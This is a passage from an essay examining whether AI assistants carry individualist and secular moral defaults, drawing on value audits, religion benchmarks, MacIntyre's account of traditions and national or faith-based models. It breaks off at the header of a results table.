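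The results for relationship advice bear more directly on Sandel's argument. There, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared much more often than their overall frequency would predict. The word "boundaries" implies a view of the self as having a private territory that relatives can trespass on. A daughter whose mother phones six times a day may find this view a relief, but one who thinks her mother's worries are her business too may find it an odd way to describe a family. However, a strong association does not show how often Claude gave such advice, and many of these users may have been describing controlling partners, in which case boundaries were the right subject.

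Huang and colleagues also recorded how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. It supported them in about 43% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. (In most of the others, the user expressed no values.) This is evidence against the view that the assistant lectures everyone on self-realisation. An engineer who said that he was bound to care for his parents would probably get help that accepted this duty. But the reframing was concentrated in conversations about mental health and personal relationships, where communitarians would expect trouble.

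The researchers did not record users' countries, so they cannot tell from the data whether Claude talks about boundaries more readily in some countries than in others. They also condensed every value into a short English label, which they warn may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives. They used Claude to label the values in its own responses. Human reviewers agreed with nearly all of the labels in a sample, but a reader who shares Claude's assumptions may not notice that they are values.

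### Knowing what people believe elsewhere

A model might lean towards individual choice because it does not know what people in other countries think. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that models understate the moral differences between countries, but it tested only small, old models such as GPT-2. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with survey answers on issues such as divorce, abortion and drinking alcohol. Many of the smaller or older models had correlations near or below zero, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed the surveyed differences between countries much more closely. The researchers had to question the GPT-4o models by a different method, so the comparison is not exact, but the results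 make ignorance a less likely explanation for any lean towards individual choice in newer models.

These results are compatible with the audit. Asking a model what Nigerians think of divorce tests its knowledge, while an unhappy wife's request for advice shows which values it applies by default. A well-read adviser in Boston could likewise describe Nigerian opinion accurately and still tell a client from Lagos to do what feels right to her.

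The knowledge may also be too general. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, gave GPT-4o the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States and asked for the social norms involved, as short rules about what is right or wrong to do. People from each country wrote rules for the same plots. Others rated the two sets about equally accurate, though the human rules did slightly better in China, and rated GPT-4o's rules as less specific to the culture. A rule that one should respect one's parents is correct nearly everywhere, but it gives the engineer little help because he is unsure how much respect requires of an only son.

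Telling the model to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference in this study. Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mostly avoided stereotypes when it wrote rules, but that stereotypes reappeared when it predicted whether people from a given country would agree with a rule. So an assistant that tries to correct its liberal default by guessing what "someone from India" would want may replace that default with a stereotype.

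### From a slant to an export

An assistant with a slant exports a worldview only if it changes how its users think. The engineer also hears from his parents, his wife and perhaps other relatives, and he may ignore the assistant. He may have consulted it to get a view from outside the family. Most of the audit's dilemmas already state the family's position, so advice that stresses the user's own wishes could supply the missing side. This argument defends a single answer well but a default less well, because an assistant that supplies the same side every time could gradually change what users regard as the normal way to think about a family.

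Researchers can test whether slanted output changes behaviour. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: pieces about their favourite food, a celebrity they admired and a festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore. Although the researchers did not tell the model to be Western, its most common suggestions for favourite food included pizza and sushi, and it often suggested Christmas for the festival.

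Indians and Americans both wrote faster with the AI's suggestions, but Americans gained more speed from each one they accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions and also edited them in more of their texts. Compared with Indians who wrote without suggestions, those who had them wrote more like Americans and tended to describe their own food and festivals as a Western outsider would. Agarwal and colleagues assigned the suggestions at random, so they can attribute this change to the AI and not to differences between the writers.

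It is less clear that the writers themselves changed. On average, GPT-4o wrote about half of the characters in the Indian participants' AI-assisted texts, so the texts would have become more American even if nobody's habits or opinions had changed. The experiment did not test whether the same people wrote differently on their own the next day. The evidence is also strongest for food and festivals, and accepting a suggested sentence about pizza does not show that someone has changed their mind about what children owe their parents. Agarwal and colleagues designed the email to the boss to bring out deeper values, but the model's common suggestions there were stock phrases such as "finds you well".

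Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that bears more directly on beliefs. In it, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views towards the model's. This makes it plausible that assistants can change moral opinions too. But an opinionated model pushes a conclusion, while an assistant that asks the engineer what he wants only sets the starting point of the conversation. This opening question could influence him less, because it gives him no claim to believe, or more, because he sees nothing to argue with.

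A direct test would give people in several countries one of two assistants to use for a few months. One assistant would start from what users want, and the other from what they owe. Researchers could ask everyone the World Values Survey's question about caring for parents both before and after those months. If the two groups' answers diverged, the assistants' starting points would have changed what people believe about duty, even though neither assistant told them what to conclude.

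## Can an assistant that surveys every moral tradition stand outside them all?

An assistant might try to avoid starting from either wants or duties by describing how several moral traditions would answer the question and letting the user choose among them. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can write such a survey from outside all traditions, because each tradition has its own standards for what counts as a good reason.

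### Encyclopaedia, genealogy and tradition

MacIntyre (1991) compares three approaches to ethics in *Three rival versions of moral enquiry*. Gifford Archives' *Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry*, a summary of the lectures behind the book, traces each approach to a late nineteenth-century text: the ninth edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality*, and *Aeterni Patris*, in which Pope Leo XIII urged Catholics to return to Thomas Aquinas.

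On MacIntyre's reading, the Britannica's leading contributors thought a good reason was one that any educated person would accept, whatever their upbringing. So they could treat the moral beliefs of all peoples as material for a single science and rank those beliefs by their progress towards rationality. James Frazer's article on taboo, for instance, explained Polynesian prohibitions to readers who did not expect Polynesians to correct them about morality. MacIntyre calls this belief in one tradition-free reason the encyclopaedic standpoint.

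Nietzsche thought that what people call reasons express their drives and their struggles for power. When priests praised humility, he thought they were making weakness look like a merit. A genealogist therefore responds to a moral argument by asking what the person making it wanted. MacIntyre objects that genealogists can't easily treat their own arguments this way, since they want readers to accept them as true.

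In MacIntyre's account, followers of Aquinas treat moral enquiry as something like a craft. An apprentice violin maker cannot at first tell a good instrument from a mediocre one and has to trust a teacher. Years later, the apprentice may criticise the teacher by standards the teacher passed on. Similarly, people may need to become fairly honest before they can see why they should refuse a bribe that nobody would discover. The reason holds for everyone, including those who cannot yet recognise it.

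### How liberalism became a tradition

MacIntyre argued in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that disputes about justice are also disputes about reasoning. Aristotle thought that reason could identify the right ends for a human life, while Hume thought that reason only served the passions. Appealing to reason would not settle a dispute between them, because they disagree about what being reasonable involves.

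Early liberals hoped to escape this problem by finding principles that any rational person would accept, but they never agreed on what those principles were. Rondel (2024), in *After Virtue's Critique of Liberalism*, quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the endlessness of this debate, once a grave defect, has become "a kind of virtue". On this view, liberals have their own conception of the good, which is to sustain a society where the debate stays open. Rondel adds that when liberals replaced neutrality of effect with neutrality of justification, they were carrying on their tradition by drawing another distinction.

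This last argument is too easy. If every refinement of liberal theory counts as evidence for MacIntyre, no liberal could ever answer him, and Larmore's distinction may be correct even though a liberal drew it. MacIntyre thinks that everyone who reasons does so within a tradition, so he does not use the word as an insult. He objects that liberals made an exception for themselves. Rawls partly conceded the point when he based his later theory on ideas he found in the public culture of democracies.

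### What a list does to the views on it

Suppose a woman's father has been unconscious for a year and doctors have asked the family whether to keep feeding him through a tube. She asks an assistant what to do. It replies that a utilitarian would weigh the benefits of keeping him alive against the burdens, a Kantian would ask what respect for him as a person requires, a Confucian would start from what a daughter owes her father, and a Catholic would say that food and water are ordinary care, which the family should normally continue. Then it asks which perspective resonates with her.

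The Catholic Church teaches that its moral view applies to everyone, not only to people with whom it resonates. Kant thought the same of the moral law, and utilitarians think the same of their theory. So the assistant has described each view fairly but then treated it as applying only to some people, which its supporters don't believe. This format suits someone who already believes that a moral outlook is a matter of personal fit.

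A liberal can reply that the woman has to decide anyway, and that even obeying a bishop is a decision. But deciding whether a claim is true differs from deciding whether it suits you. Jurors decide whether a defendant is guilty, and it would be absurd to ask them which verdict resonates with them. The assistant could easily fix this part of the problem by asking which view she thinks is right and mentioning that Catholics regard this duty as binding on everyone.

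The missing reasons are harder to supply. The Catholic answer depends on a distinction between ordinary and extraordinary care that theologians developed over centuries. A priest applying it would ask whether the father's body can still absorb the food, because if it can't, the duty may lapse. A one-sentence summary gives the woman a verdict without the means to judge whether it follows or even covers her case. She also doesn't see which views the assistant left out. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis), Brian Boyd quotes MacIntyre's remark that "power lies with those who are able to determine what the alternatives are" and applies it to AI.

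### A weighted average of humanity

Another way to use many traditions is to combine them. In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view" (quoted in Fauria, 2026, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, Associated Press).

This was an offhand remark, but combining moral views runs into a logical problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Imagine that humanity consists of three equal groups with these opinions about the woman's question:

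| | A family must always give ordinary care | Tube feeding is ordinary care | The family must continue tube feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every group is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. An assistant could combine only the conclusions, but then it would have no shared reason to give her. Or it could combine only the premises and reach a conclusion that two-thirds of humanity rejects. MacIntyre would say that the groups' conclusions make sense only together with their reasons, and averaging separates the two. Somebody also has to choose the weights, which means deciding whether to count each person, each tradition or each page of text equally.

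Boyd describes a more careful method that the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, tried with funding from OpenAI. A chatbot interviewed 500 people about how ChatGPT should answer hard questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. One participant said that ChatGPT should tell her to do what Jesus would want. After follow-up questions, the system summarised the underlying value on a card called "Religious Adherence", meaning that ChatGPT should help users follow their own religious beliefs. Participants then voted on when that value was wiser than related ones, such as "faith-anchored personal growth".

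The card replaces the participant's appeal to the authority of Jesus with an appeal to the authority of the user's beliefs, whatever they are. A Hindu or an atheist could vote for the card, so it is much easier to combine with other people's values, but it expresses a liberal principle about religion more than a Christian one. Participants did not seem to object to such changes, since 89% agreed that the method had treated their preferred value fairly.

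The anthropologist Webb Keane told Fauria that it is a mistake to treat religion as a source of moral principles to extract from doctrine, ritual and relationships. This favours religions that resemble a rule book, mostly the Abrahamic ones, and distorts those whose members do not see them primarily as ethical systems. Keane's objection is also a problem for MacIntyre, whose account of traditions as long arguments with canonical texts fits Catholic theology much better than it fits a village's offerings to its ancestors.

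Anthropic consulted members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It said in a blog post that it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, and that it sought "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms". This is more thoughtful than averaging the groups' views, but when the groups disagree, someone still has to decide which parts of that thinking are sound. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, said that living traditions absorb ideas from others organically, whereas AI tends to mix everything together until none of it makes sense.

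### Can one tradition show that another is wrong?

If standards of reasoning belong to traditions, it may seem that no tradition can refute another. MacIntyre would then be a relativist, and an assistant's honest answer would be a list of options after all.

MacIntyre replies that a tradition can fail by its own standards. In what he calls an epistemological crisis, its members can no longer solve problems they consider important, and their attempts keep producing new contradictions. To get out of it, they need ideas that solve the problems, explain why the old ideas failed, and keep enough of the old beliefs to continue the same tradition. Sometimes only a rival tradition can supply such an explanation. The members then have good reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival is superior. His great example, in a 1977 essay, is Galileo, whose physics also explained why his predecessors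 had got stuck. *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) treats that essay as the start of MacIntyre's mature work.

Such a clear defeat is harder to find in ethics. Utilitarians and Kantians have known about each other's difficulties for two centuries, and neither side has conceded. The test also seems to rely on a standard, consistency, that belongs to no single tradition. MacIntyre accepts that everyone depends on logic but thinks that logic alone settles very little. So he has shown that rational defeat is possible, which is enough to answer the relativist, but not that it happens often enough to help someone who has to decide soon.

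Traditions do change for internal reasons, however. In 1864, Pope Pius IX condemned the claim that everyone is free to adopt the religion they judge to be true. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right, arguing from human dignity and scripture. Catholics still dispute whether this was a reversal, but either way the council had to justify it to other Catholics. Averaging Catholic and liberal opinion might have produced a similar policy without giving any Catholic a reason to accept it.

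### Bilingual speaker or encyclopaedist?

According to MacIntyre, people can judge a rival tradition only after learning its language as a "second first language". They have to learn it as a child would, by taking part in the life of its speakers rather than by matching its sentences to their own. They can then notice what does not translate. His example is the city that Irish speakers called Doire Columcille and Protestant settlers called Londonderry. Both names refer to the same place, but one recalls Saint Columba's oak grove and the other the London companies behind the settlement, so neither translates the other. MacIntyre contrasts such bilingual speakers with speakers of modern international English, who tend to assume that they can express anything in it.

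A language model has a fair claim to be bilingual. It learned Latin, Arabic and Chinese largely from texts in those languages, and it can set out a question as Aquinas did, with the objections first and the replies last. It has never fasted or nursed a parent, but this lack of experience may matter less than it seems. MacIntyre's own model of someone at home in two traditions is Aquinas, who combined Aristotle's philosophy with Augustine's. Aquinas never lived in a Greek city, and he read Aristotle in Latin translation nearly sixteen centuries after Aristotle's death.

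But Aquinas used his knowledge to work out which of his authorities was right on each point, and other scholars could hold him to his answers. An assistant that lists four views and stops uses a bilingual speaker's knowledge only to describe them, as an encyclopaedia would. Developers could change this, since it depends mostly on how they train the assistant's default behaviour. Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's social norms were accurate but unspecific also gives some reason to doubt that the knowledge itself is deep enough, at least in older models.

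Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is more hopeful about the same breadth. Rawls sought impartiality by asking people to forget who they are. A language model has no class, gender or nationality to forget, and it has learned from the writings of people with many different identities. Neuman suggests that it might therefore approximate a "view from everywhere".

He offers this as a hypothesis and lists other explanations for answers that sound impartial. The model might be averaging its training text, repeating the opinions of the educated English speakers who wrote much of it, or using the inclusive language that post-training rewarded. He proposes comparing models before and after post-training to tell these explanations apart. He would also give them dilemmas about invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, and see whether their decisions change when familiar names replace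 the invented ones. His October 2026 draft reports no results from these tests.

The tests could expose prejudice but could not show that a model stands outside every tradition. Neuman looks for equal basic liberties, concern for the worst-off and indifference to identity, so a model that passed would meet Rawlsian standards. He himself warns that calling such answers unbiased would make one historical morality the standard for judging all others.

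### Does an adviser have to take part?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Common Goods*, Ferdman (2025) uses MacIntyre to argue that AI can be neither a moral agent nor a moral adviser. The argument relies on MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a cooperative activity with goods that people can achieve only by doing it well. A child who plays chess only for sweets has no reason not to cheat, but one who comes to enjoy the strategy would gain nothing by cheating. Ferdman argues that people work out what is good for them through shared practices and relationships, as parents, colleagues or neighbours, so they have to deliberate together about their common good, and that AI cannot take part in those deliberations.

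Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) had proposed almost the opposite in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. Their adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and would work from each user's own principles and values. They argue that this would strengthen people's moral autonomy. From MacIntyre's point of view, it could help users become more consistent, but it would start from the values that a good teacher might want to correct. Giubilini and Savulescu can answer that users would also revise their values as they weighed them against particular cases.

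Ferdman's conclusion seems too strong. The *Summa Theologiae* can't deliberate with anyone, yet MacIntyre thought that people could learn from it how to live. Aquinas did take part in a tradition, but so did many of the people whose writing a model learned from. Ferdman's argument does show that an assistant cannot replace the people with whom the woman has to decide about her father. Her brothers will have to live with the decision, and they may know what he would have wanted. Ferdman also warns that relying on AI could weaken the skills that people need for such conversations. This prediction about behaviour needs the same kind of long-term study as Taylor's worry about advice.

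### When a user asks for a survey

A student who asks how different religions view cremation wants a survey, and giving her one does not imply that religious beliefs are matters of taste. MacIntyre, who compared traditions throughout his career, would ask that each entry include the tradition's reasons, what its members say about rival traditions, and the problems they admit they have not solved.

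The woman with the unconscious father asked what she should do. Boyd suggests that a chatbot should decline to answer certain moral questions until it knows which tradition the user wants it to answer from. This would suit a practising Catholic. But many people have no single tradition, and asking them to pick one gives them the same list of options at an earlier stage.

MacIntyre's argument does not support an assistant that teaches everyone Aquinas, either. He thought the modern state unfit to promote a vision of the good, and Rondel quotes him calling its neutrality "an important fiction" that helps to protect civil liberties. He would hardly have trusted a technology company more than the state. An assistant could instead ask the woman what she and her father already believe they owe each other, and reason with her from there. If she doesn't know, a list of views may be the best place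 to start, as long as the assistant presents them as rival claims about what she ought to do.

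## Do assistants leave religion out, and does that take a side?

The imagined answer about the feeding tube included a Catholic view. But real assistants seldom bring up religion unless the user does, according to a benchmark that researchers from four religious universities released in May 2026. A developer could defend this by saying that secular reasons are the ones everybody can use. The philosophers Taylor and Nicholas Wolterstorff, both Christians, deny that secular reasons are neutral.

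### What is left when religion is taken away

In *A Secular Age* (2007), Taylor argues that people had to invent the outlook he calls exclusive humanism, which they developed over several centuries. It recognises no goal beyond human flourishing and has ideals of its own, such as being true to oneself. He rejects what he calls subtraction stories, in which science discredited religion and left ordinary human life as it had always been underneath. If he is right, an answer that leaves God out expresses one particular outlook rather than what all outlooks have in common.

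Guilt is one of his examples. Christians saw much of what troubles people as sin, for which a person can repent, while people with a therapeutic outlook see more of it as sickness, which needs treatment. The therapeutic description may sound more neutral, but it conflicts with the Christian account of what is wrong.

Wolterstorff objected to the demand that citizens argue about laws in terms that don't depend on their religion. In *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), a debate with Robert Audi, he argued that many believers think their faith requires them to base their decisions about justice on it, so asking them to restate their reasons in secular terms is asking them to act against their religion. He added that people notice religious reasons at once but often miss secular outlooks that are just as sweeping. People will tell a farmer who opposes a mine because God entrusted the land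 to his family that he needs another argument, but they probably won't say the same to a neighbour who opposes it because it would reduce total happiness.

In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), Rawls replies that citizens may bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, as long as someone in due course offers political reasons that support the same conclusion. He called this the proviso, and he denied that these public reasons are secular reasons. Utilitarianism is a comprehensive doctrine too, so the neighbour has to supply a further argument just as the farmer does. The rule is therefore even-handed, but people may still apply it unevenly, and it doesn't help a believer who has no further argument to offer.

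### A rule for judges and a question from a widow

Rawls meant public reason to apply mainly to judges, officials and candidates, and to citizens voting on basic political questions. He exempted everyday conversation. A widow's question about how to get through her first Ramadan alone falls outside that scope, so a developer can't cite Rawls to justify leaving prayer out of the answer.

A developer who applied the rule anyway would have to cut much of the secular advice too, because "be true to yourself" is no more a shared political value than "trust in God". A better defence of silence is that the assistant doesn't know what the widow believes. Whether that defence works depends partly on what assistants leave out and whether people want it included.

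### The AllFaith benchmark

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested 27 models for the Consortium for Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI, whose members work at Brigham Young University (BYU), Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. They define omissive bias as the systematic failure to bring up a perspective that would be relevant to the answer. Since every answer leaves something out, they decided which omissions matter by comparing the answers with what people expect.

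The benchmark began with 343 questions that don't mention religion, such as "How to practice forgiveness?" A sample of 1,125 US adults each rated ten of them on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, using a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The final benchmark included 150 of the questions. Each model answered each question once, with no instructions from a deploying company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers for mentions of religion. Any mention earned full credit, so "talk to a friend or your imam" counted as much as a page on repentance.

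Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* compares how often people expected religion in an answer with how often models mentioned it. For grief and loss, people expected it in 59% of answers and models mentioned it in 16%. The figures were 55% and 10% for family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for personal ethics.

### How much of the gap is real?

The researchers kept the 150 of 343 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most, which inflates the average gap. Chance inflates it further, because each question had only about 33 ratings and some were probably included because their raters happened to be unusually devout. Across all 343 questions, the average rating was around "maybe" and the models still generally left religion out, so the omission is not limited to the selected questions. But the size of the gap on those 150 is not an estimate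 for moral questions in general.

Of the final 150 questions, 109 came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Two AI models, one of them GPT-5, had earlier screened the candidates under instructions to keep only questions where religion "likely SHOULD" be part of the answer. The benchmark therefore can't show how often religion is relevant to what people ask. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, which suggests that a model can recognise religion's relevance when asked and still leave religion out by default.

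The survey asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", not about chatbots, and "expect" can mean "predict" or "want". A man going through a divorce may expect his neighbour to mention church and dread it. He may also welcome it from a neighbour who has known him for years but not from a chatbot. Wingate and colleagues do not explain how they turned the five-point ratings into percentages, which matters because the typical rating was "maybe".

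All the raters were American, so their expectations can't set a standard for users in Stockholm or Lagos. Of the 41 questions that did not come from WildChat, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials and the rest from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic contributors. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation supplied any of them.

The scoring may also have missed some religious references. A GPT-5.4 answer published as an example of one with no religious content ends by suggesting "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". Under the benchmark's own rule, mentioning a spiritual advisor should probably have counted.

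The researchers' employers have an interest in the result. BYU belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and one of the church's apostles gave the keynote when the consortium announced its work. This doesn't make the data wrong, and the paper's claims are more cautious than the publicity. BYU's headline was that all major models "ignore faith", and in the same announcement a Notre Dame researcher complained of AI that "actively excludes" religious voices. Wingate and colleagues write that they do not read their results as evidence of anti-religious bias. They suspect that the models leave religion out by accident, because their training favours secular, therapeutic or procedural advice.

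### When an omission takes a side

An answer can leave God out without denying that God exists, as a recipe for soup does. GPT-5.4 came closer to taking a side when a user who had made many mistakes in the past year asked what to do. It suggested sorting them into things to fix, people to apologise to, and things that are "unchangeable", from which one can only learn. If one of the mistakes was cruelty to a brother who has since died, a Catholic or a Muslim would say that the user can still ask God for forgiveness. The model's three groups have no place for this, so they presuppose something that believers dispute, much as Taylor would predict. Adding one sentence about a priest would get the answer full credit on the benchmark without changing the groups.

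Another of the paper's examples shows the opposite problem. GPT-5.4 was asked how old the universe is and said about 13.8 billion years, and the researchers faulted it for not mentioning creation narratives. But someone who asks for the age of the universe probably wants a number, and many believers accept that figure. People's expectations are a poor guide because an assistant that added a young-earth view whenever people expected it would mislead them about the evidence.

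### Advice about changing faith

The consortium's companion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), examined how models respond when religion is the subject. The researchers told 20 models that the user had always belonged to one faith and felt drawn to another, and asked for the models' thoughts. They tested all 182 ordered pairs of 14 positions, including atheism and agnosticism. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers.

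For each faith, the researchers compared the average score for joining with the average score for leaving. If a model's answers averaged 5 for joining and 3 for leaving, it favoured that faith by 2 points. Across all the models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism were the most favoured, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism the least. But scores often differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of every kind, and the others tended to encourage them.

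Israelsen and colleagues point out that unequal treatment of religions isn't necessarily bias. Some religions don't accept converts, and some demand much more of their members than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. A good friend might give the same warning, but someone who thinks the Witnesses may be right about God also needs to know whether they are, which the warning doesn't address.

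Models rarely mention religion, yet they favour Catholicism over atheism. One explanation is that a model can encourage religion for secular reasons, and these models often judge a faith by what it does for the user. DeepSeek Chat v3.1 told an atheist drawn to Sikhism that this was "a move toward meaning, community, and ethical living". An exclusive humanist could recommend a religion on those grounds. There are exceptions, such as when Grok told a user that a lasting attraction to Christianity might be what Christians call grace.

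### How many people ask, and how secular are the models?

OpenAI published an analysis of religious use of ChatGPT in October 2026. According to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026), about 45% of the requests about religion concerned Islam and 34% Christianity, followed by Hinduism (4%), Judaism (2%) and Buddhism (1%). About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, and about 16 million were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. No member institution of the consortium represents Islam, the religion with the largest share of requests.

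Seventy million would be about 0.4% of a week's messages at the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion a day given in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The consortium estimated roughly 5% for a public set of chatbot conversations, so the share depends heavily on whose conversations one counts and what one counts as religious. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how OpenAI would even recognise a request about Pagan practice. These figures probably include few people who, like the widow, might ask about loneliness without mentioning their faith.

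The Economist gave 25 AI models the World Values Survey and placed them on a scale from traditional to secular values, as Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) describes. Douglas Jacoby's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, a repost of a later Economist article, reports that OpenAI's models were more secular than respondents in any country. The investor Tunguz notes that the models differed widely from one another.

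This is weaker evidence about advice than it looks. The usual version of the scale asks, among other things, how important God is in the respondent's life and how proud they are of their nationality. A language model has no nationality, and an answer that God is unimportant in its life may be accurate. Unless the models answered on behalf of a person, their secular score partly reflects that they are machines.

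### Preaching, silence and asking

An assistant that raises religion unasked may seem to preach. In *A Humanist Warning to OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a user who speaks of religious trauma objects to words such as "blessed" and "sacred" in answers to secular requests for emotional support. But if an assistant never raises religion, it makes the secular answer standard, and people who get that answer every day may come to see prayer as out of place in serious advice. No long-term study has yet shown this effect.

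Wingate and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the assistant mentions religious support as one option, asks whether the user wants a religious perspective, or suggests talking to clergy. Critics suspect their motives. Roll to Disbelieve (2026), a sceptic's blog, says that religious leaders want to control AI to protect their jobs and authority. The consortium's slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) also suggest that AI could "amplify the good in religion", which goes beyond representing it fairly. But the proposal could be sensible whatever its authors' motives.

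Asking users about their religion respects OpenAI's ban on guessing a user's viewpoint, but someone in a country that punishes apostasy may not want to tell a technology company what they believe, and few people want a question about their faith before every piece of advice. A conditional suggestion, such as "if you belong to a religious community, someone there may be able to help", requires no disclosure and is easy to ignore. It also suits OpenAI's stated aim, quoted in the Christian Post, of "strengthening rather than replacing human relationships and institutions". An assistant that recommends therapists but not imams serves that aim for only some relationships and institutions.

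The proposal's weakness is that it treats religion as a resource. A list that puts prayer next to journalling and exercise offers it as a way to feel better, but the widow may pray because she believes she owes it to God. Taylor's objection would apply to that list as much as to an answer that leaves religion out. The assistant would do better to make the short suggestion first and, if she takes it up, reason with her in the terms of her faith. Researchers could test this by showing bereaved people of different faiths, and of none, answers with and without the suggestion and asking which they wanted from an assistant. Developers need to know this, and the survey asked about two ordinary people instead.

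## Are national, regional and faith-based models a real alternative?

A Muslim widow in Kano who asks a general assistant about mourning may get an answer based on her own tradition only if she requests one. An assistant built by Nigerian Muslims could give that answer by default. It could start from the waiting period of four months and ten days that Islamic law sets for widows, and from what families in Kano expect of a widow during that time.

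Governments, universities and religious developers have begun to build models for their own countries, regions and faiths. The communitarian case for these models is that a community should get advice in its own terms and be able to correct the model that gives it. For example, scholars in Kano could probably persuade a local developer to fix a mistake about mourning more easily than they could persuade a company in San Francisco.

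Catholic social teaching addresses this with the principle of subsidiarity. Pope Pius XI wrote in 1931 that a larger association should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves, and should help them instead. Leo XIV (2026) applies the principle to technology companies in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical about AI, saying that they must not impose decisions from above. On this view, a company that decides how an assistant talks about marriage in Manila does something wrong even if it decides well, because families, schools and parishes there could have worked it out. But a ministry in Manila also stands above those families and parishes, so subsidiarity does not favour a national model as such. It also allows a foreign company to supply a model if the company lets each community decide how the model should answer.

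### From a whole model to a library

The most thorough way to build a community's model is to train one from scratch, as Swiss public institutions did with Apertus, released in 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments that draws on work on Apertus, notes that this method lets the builder control every aspect of training, including "the values and knowledge embedded in the system". In practice this control is limited, because a model needs trillions of words, more than Switzerland produces, so much of the text still comes from web pages written elsewhere.

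Downloading an existing model and continuing its training on local text is much cheaper than training a new one. Singapore's government pays for SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Burmese, Khmer and Tamil. A recent version builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Latam-GPT similarly builds on Meta's Llama. Linna (2026), in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, describes it as an attempt to combat the linguistic biases and cultural limitations of other models.

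Developers can also use local examples or ratings in post-training, leaving a model's knowledge mostly unchanged. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM relies partly on this step, and its developers reported in 2024 that extensive training on human preferences could make up for a model's smaller size. *LKValues* (2026) describes a similar result for Sri Lanka. After training on Sri Lankan values, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) reached 84% accuracy on value questions in Sinhala, compared with 64% for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. Some other training runs brought no improvement.

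Local raters may teach a model less about values than one would expect. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons people gave for preferring one model's answer to another in conversations about values and controversial topics, in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A model trained on which of two answers Saudi raters prefer may therefore mostly learn what Saudis find helpful.

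The shallowest method leaves the model unchanged. Software searches an approved library for relevant passages, and an ordinary model writes an answer from them. Magisterium AI does this with Catholic documents. *Matthew Harvey Sanders on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (Sanders, 2026) describes its creator as a guest at the Vatican launch of the encyclical, but his company, not the Holy See, makes the product. The Islamic chatbot Ansari searches the Quran and collections of hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), and the developers of Qatar's Fanar built a similar system for religious questions. This method makes quotations more reliable, but the underlying model still frames the answer. For example, if a man asks whether to leave his wife, the model may draw on the right teaching on marriage but still begin by discussing his happiness.

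### Do national models know their own countries better?

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models built by companies or institutes as national alternatives, along with GPT-4o and Llama 3 from the United States. It used 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions for each of six languages, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil-service exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in five of the languages.

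| Language | Home model | Home model's score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
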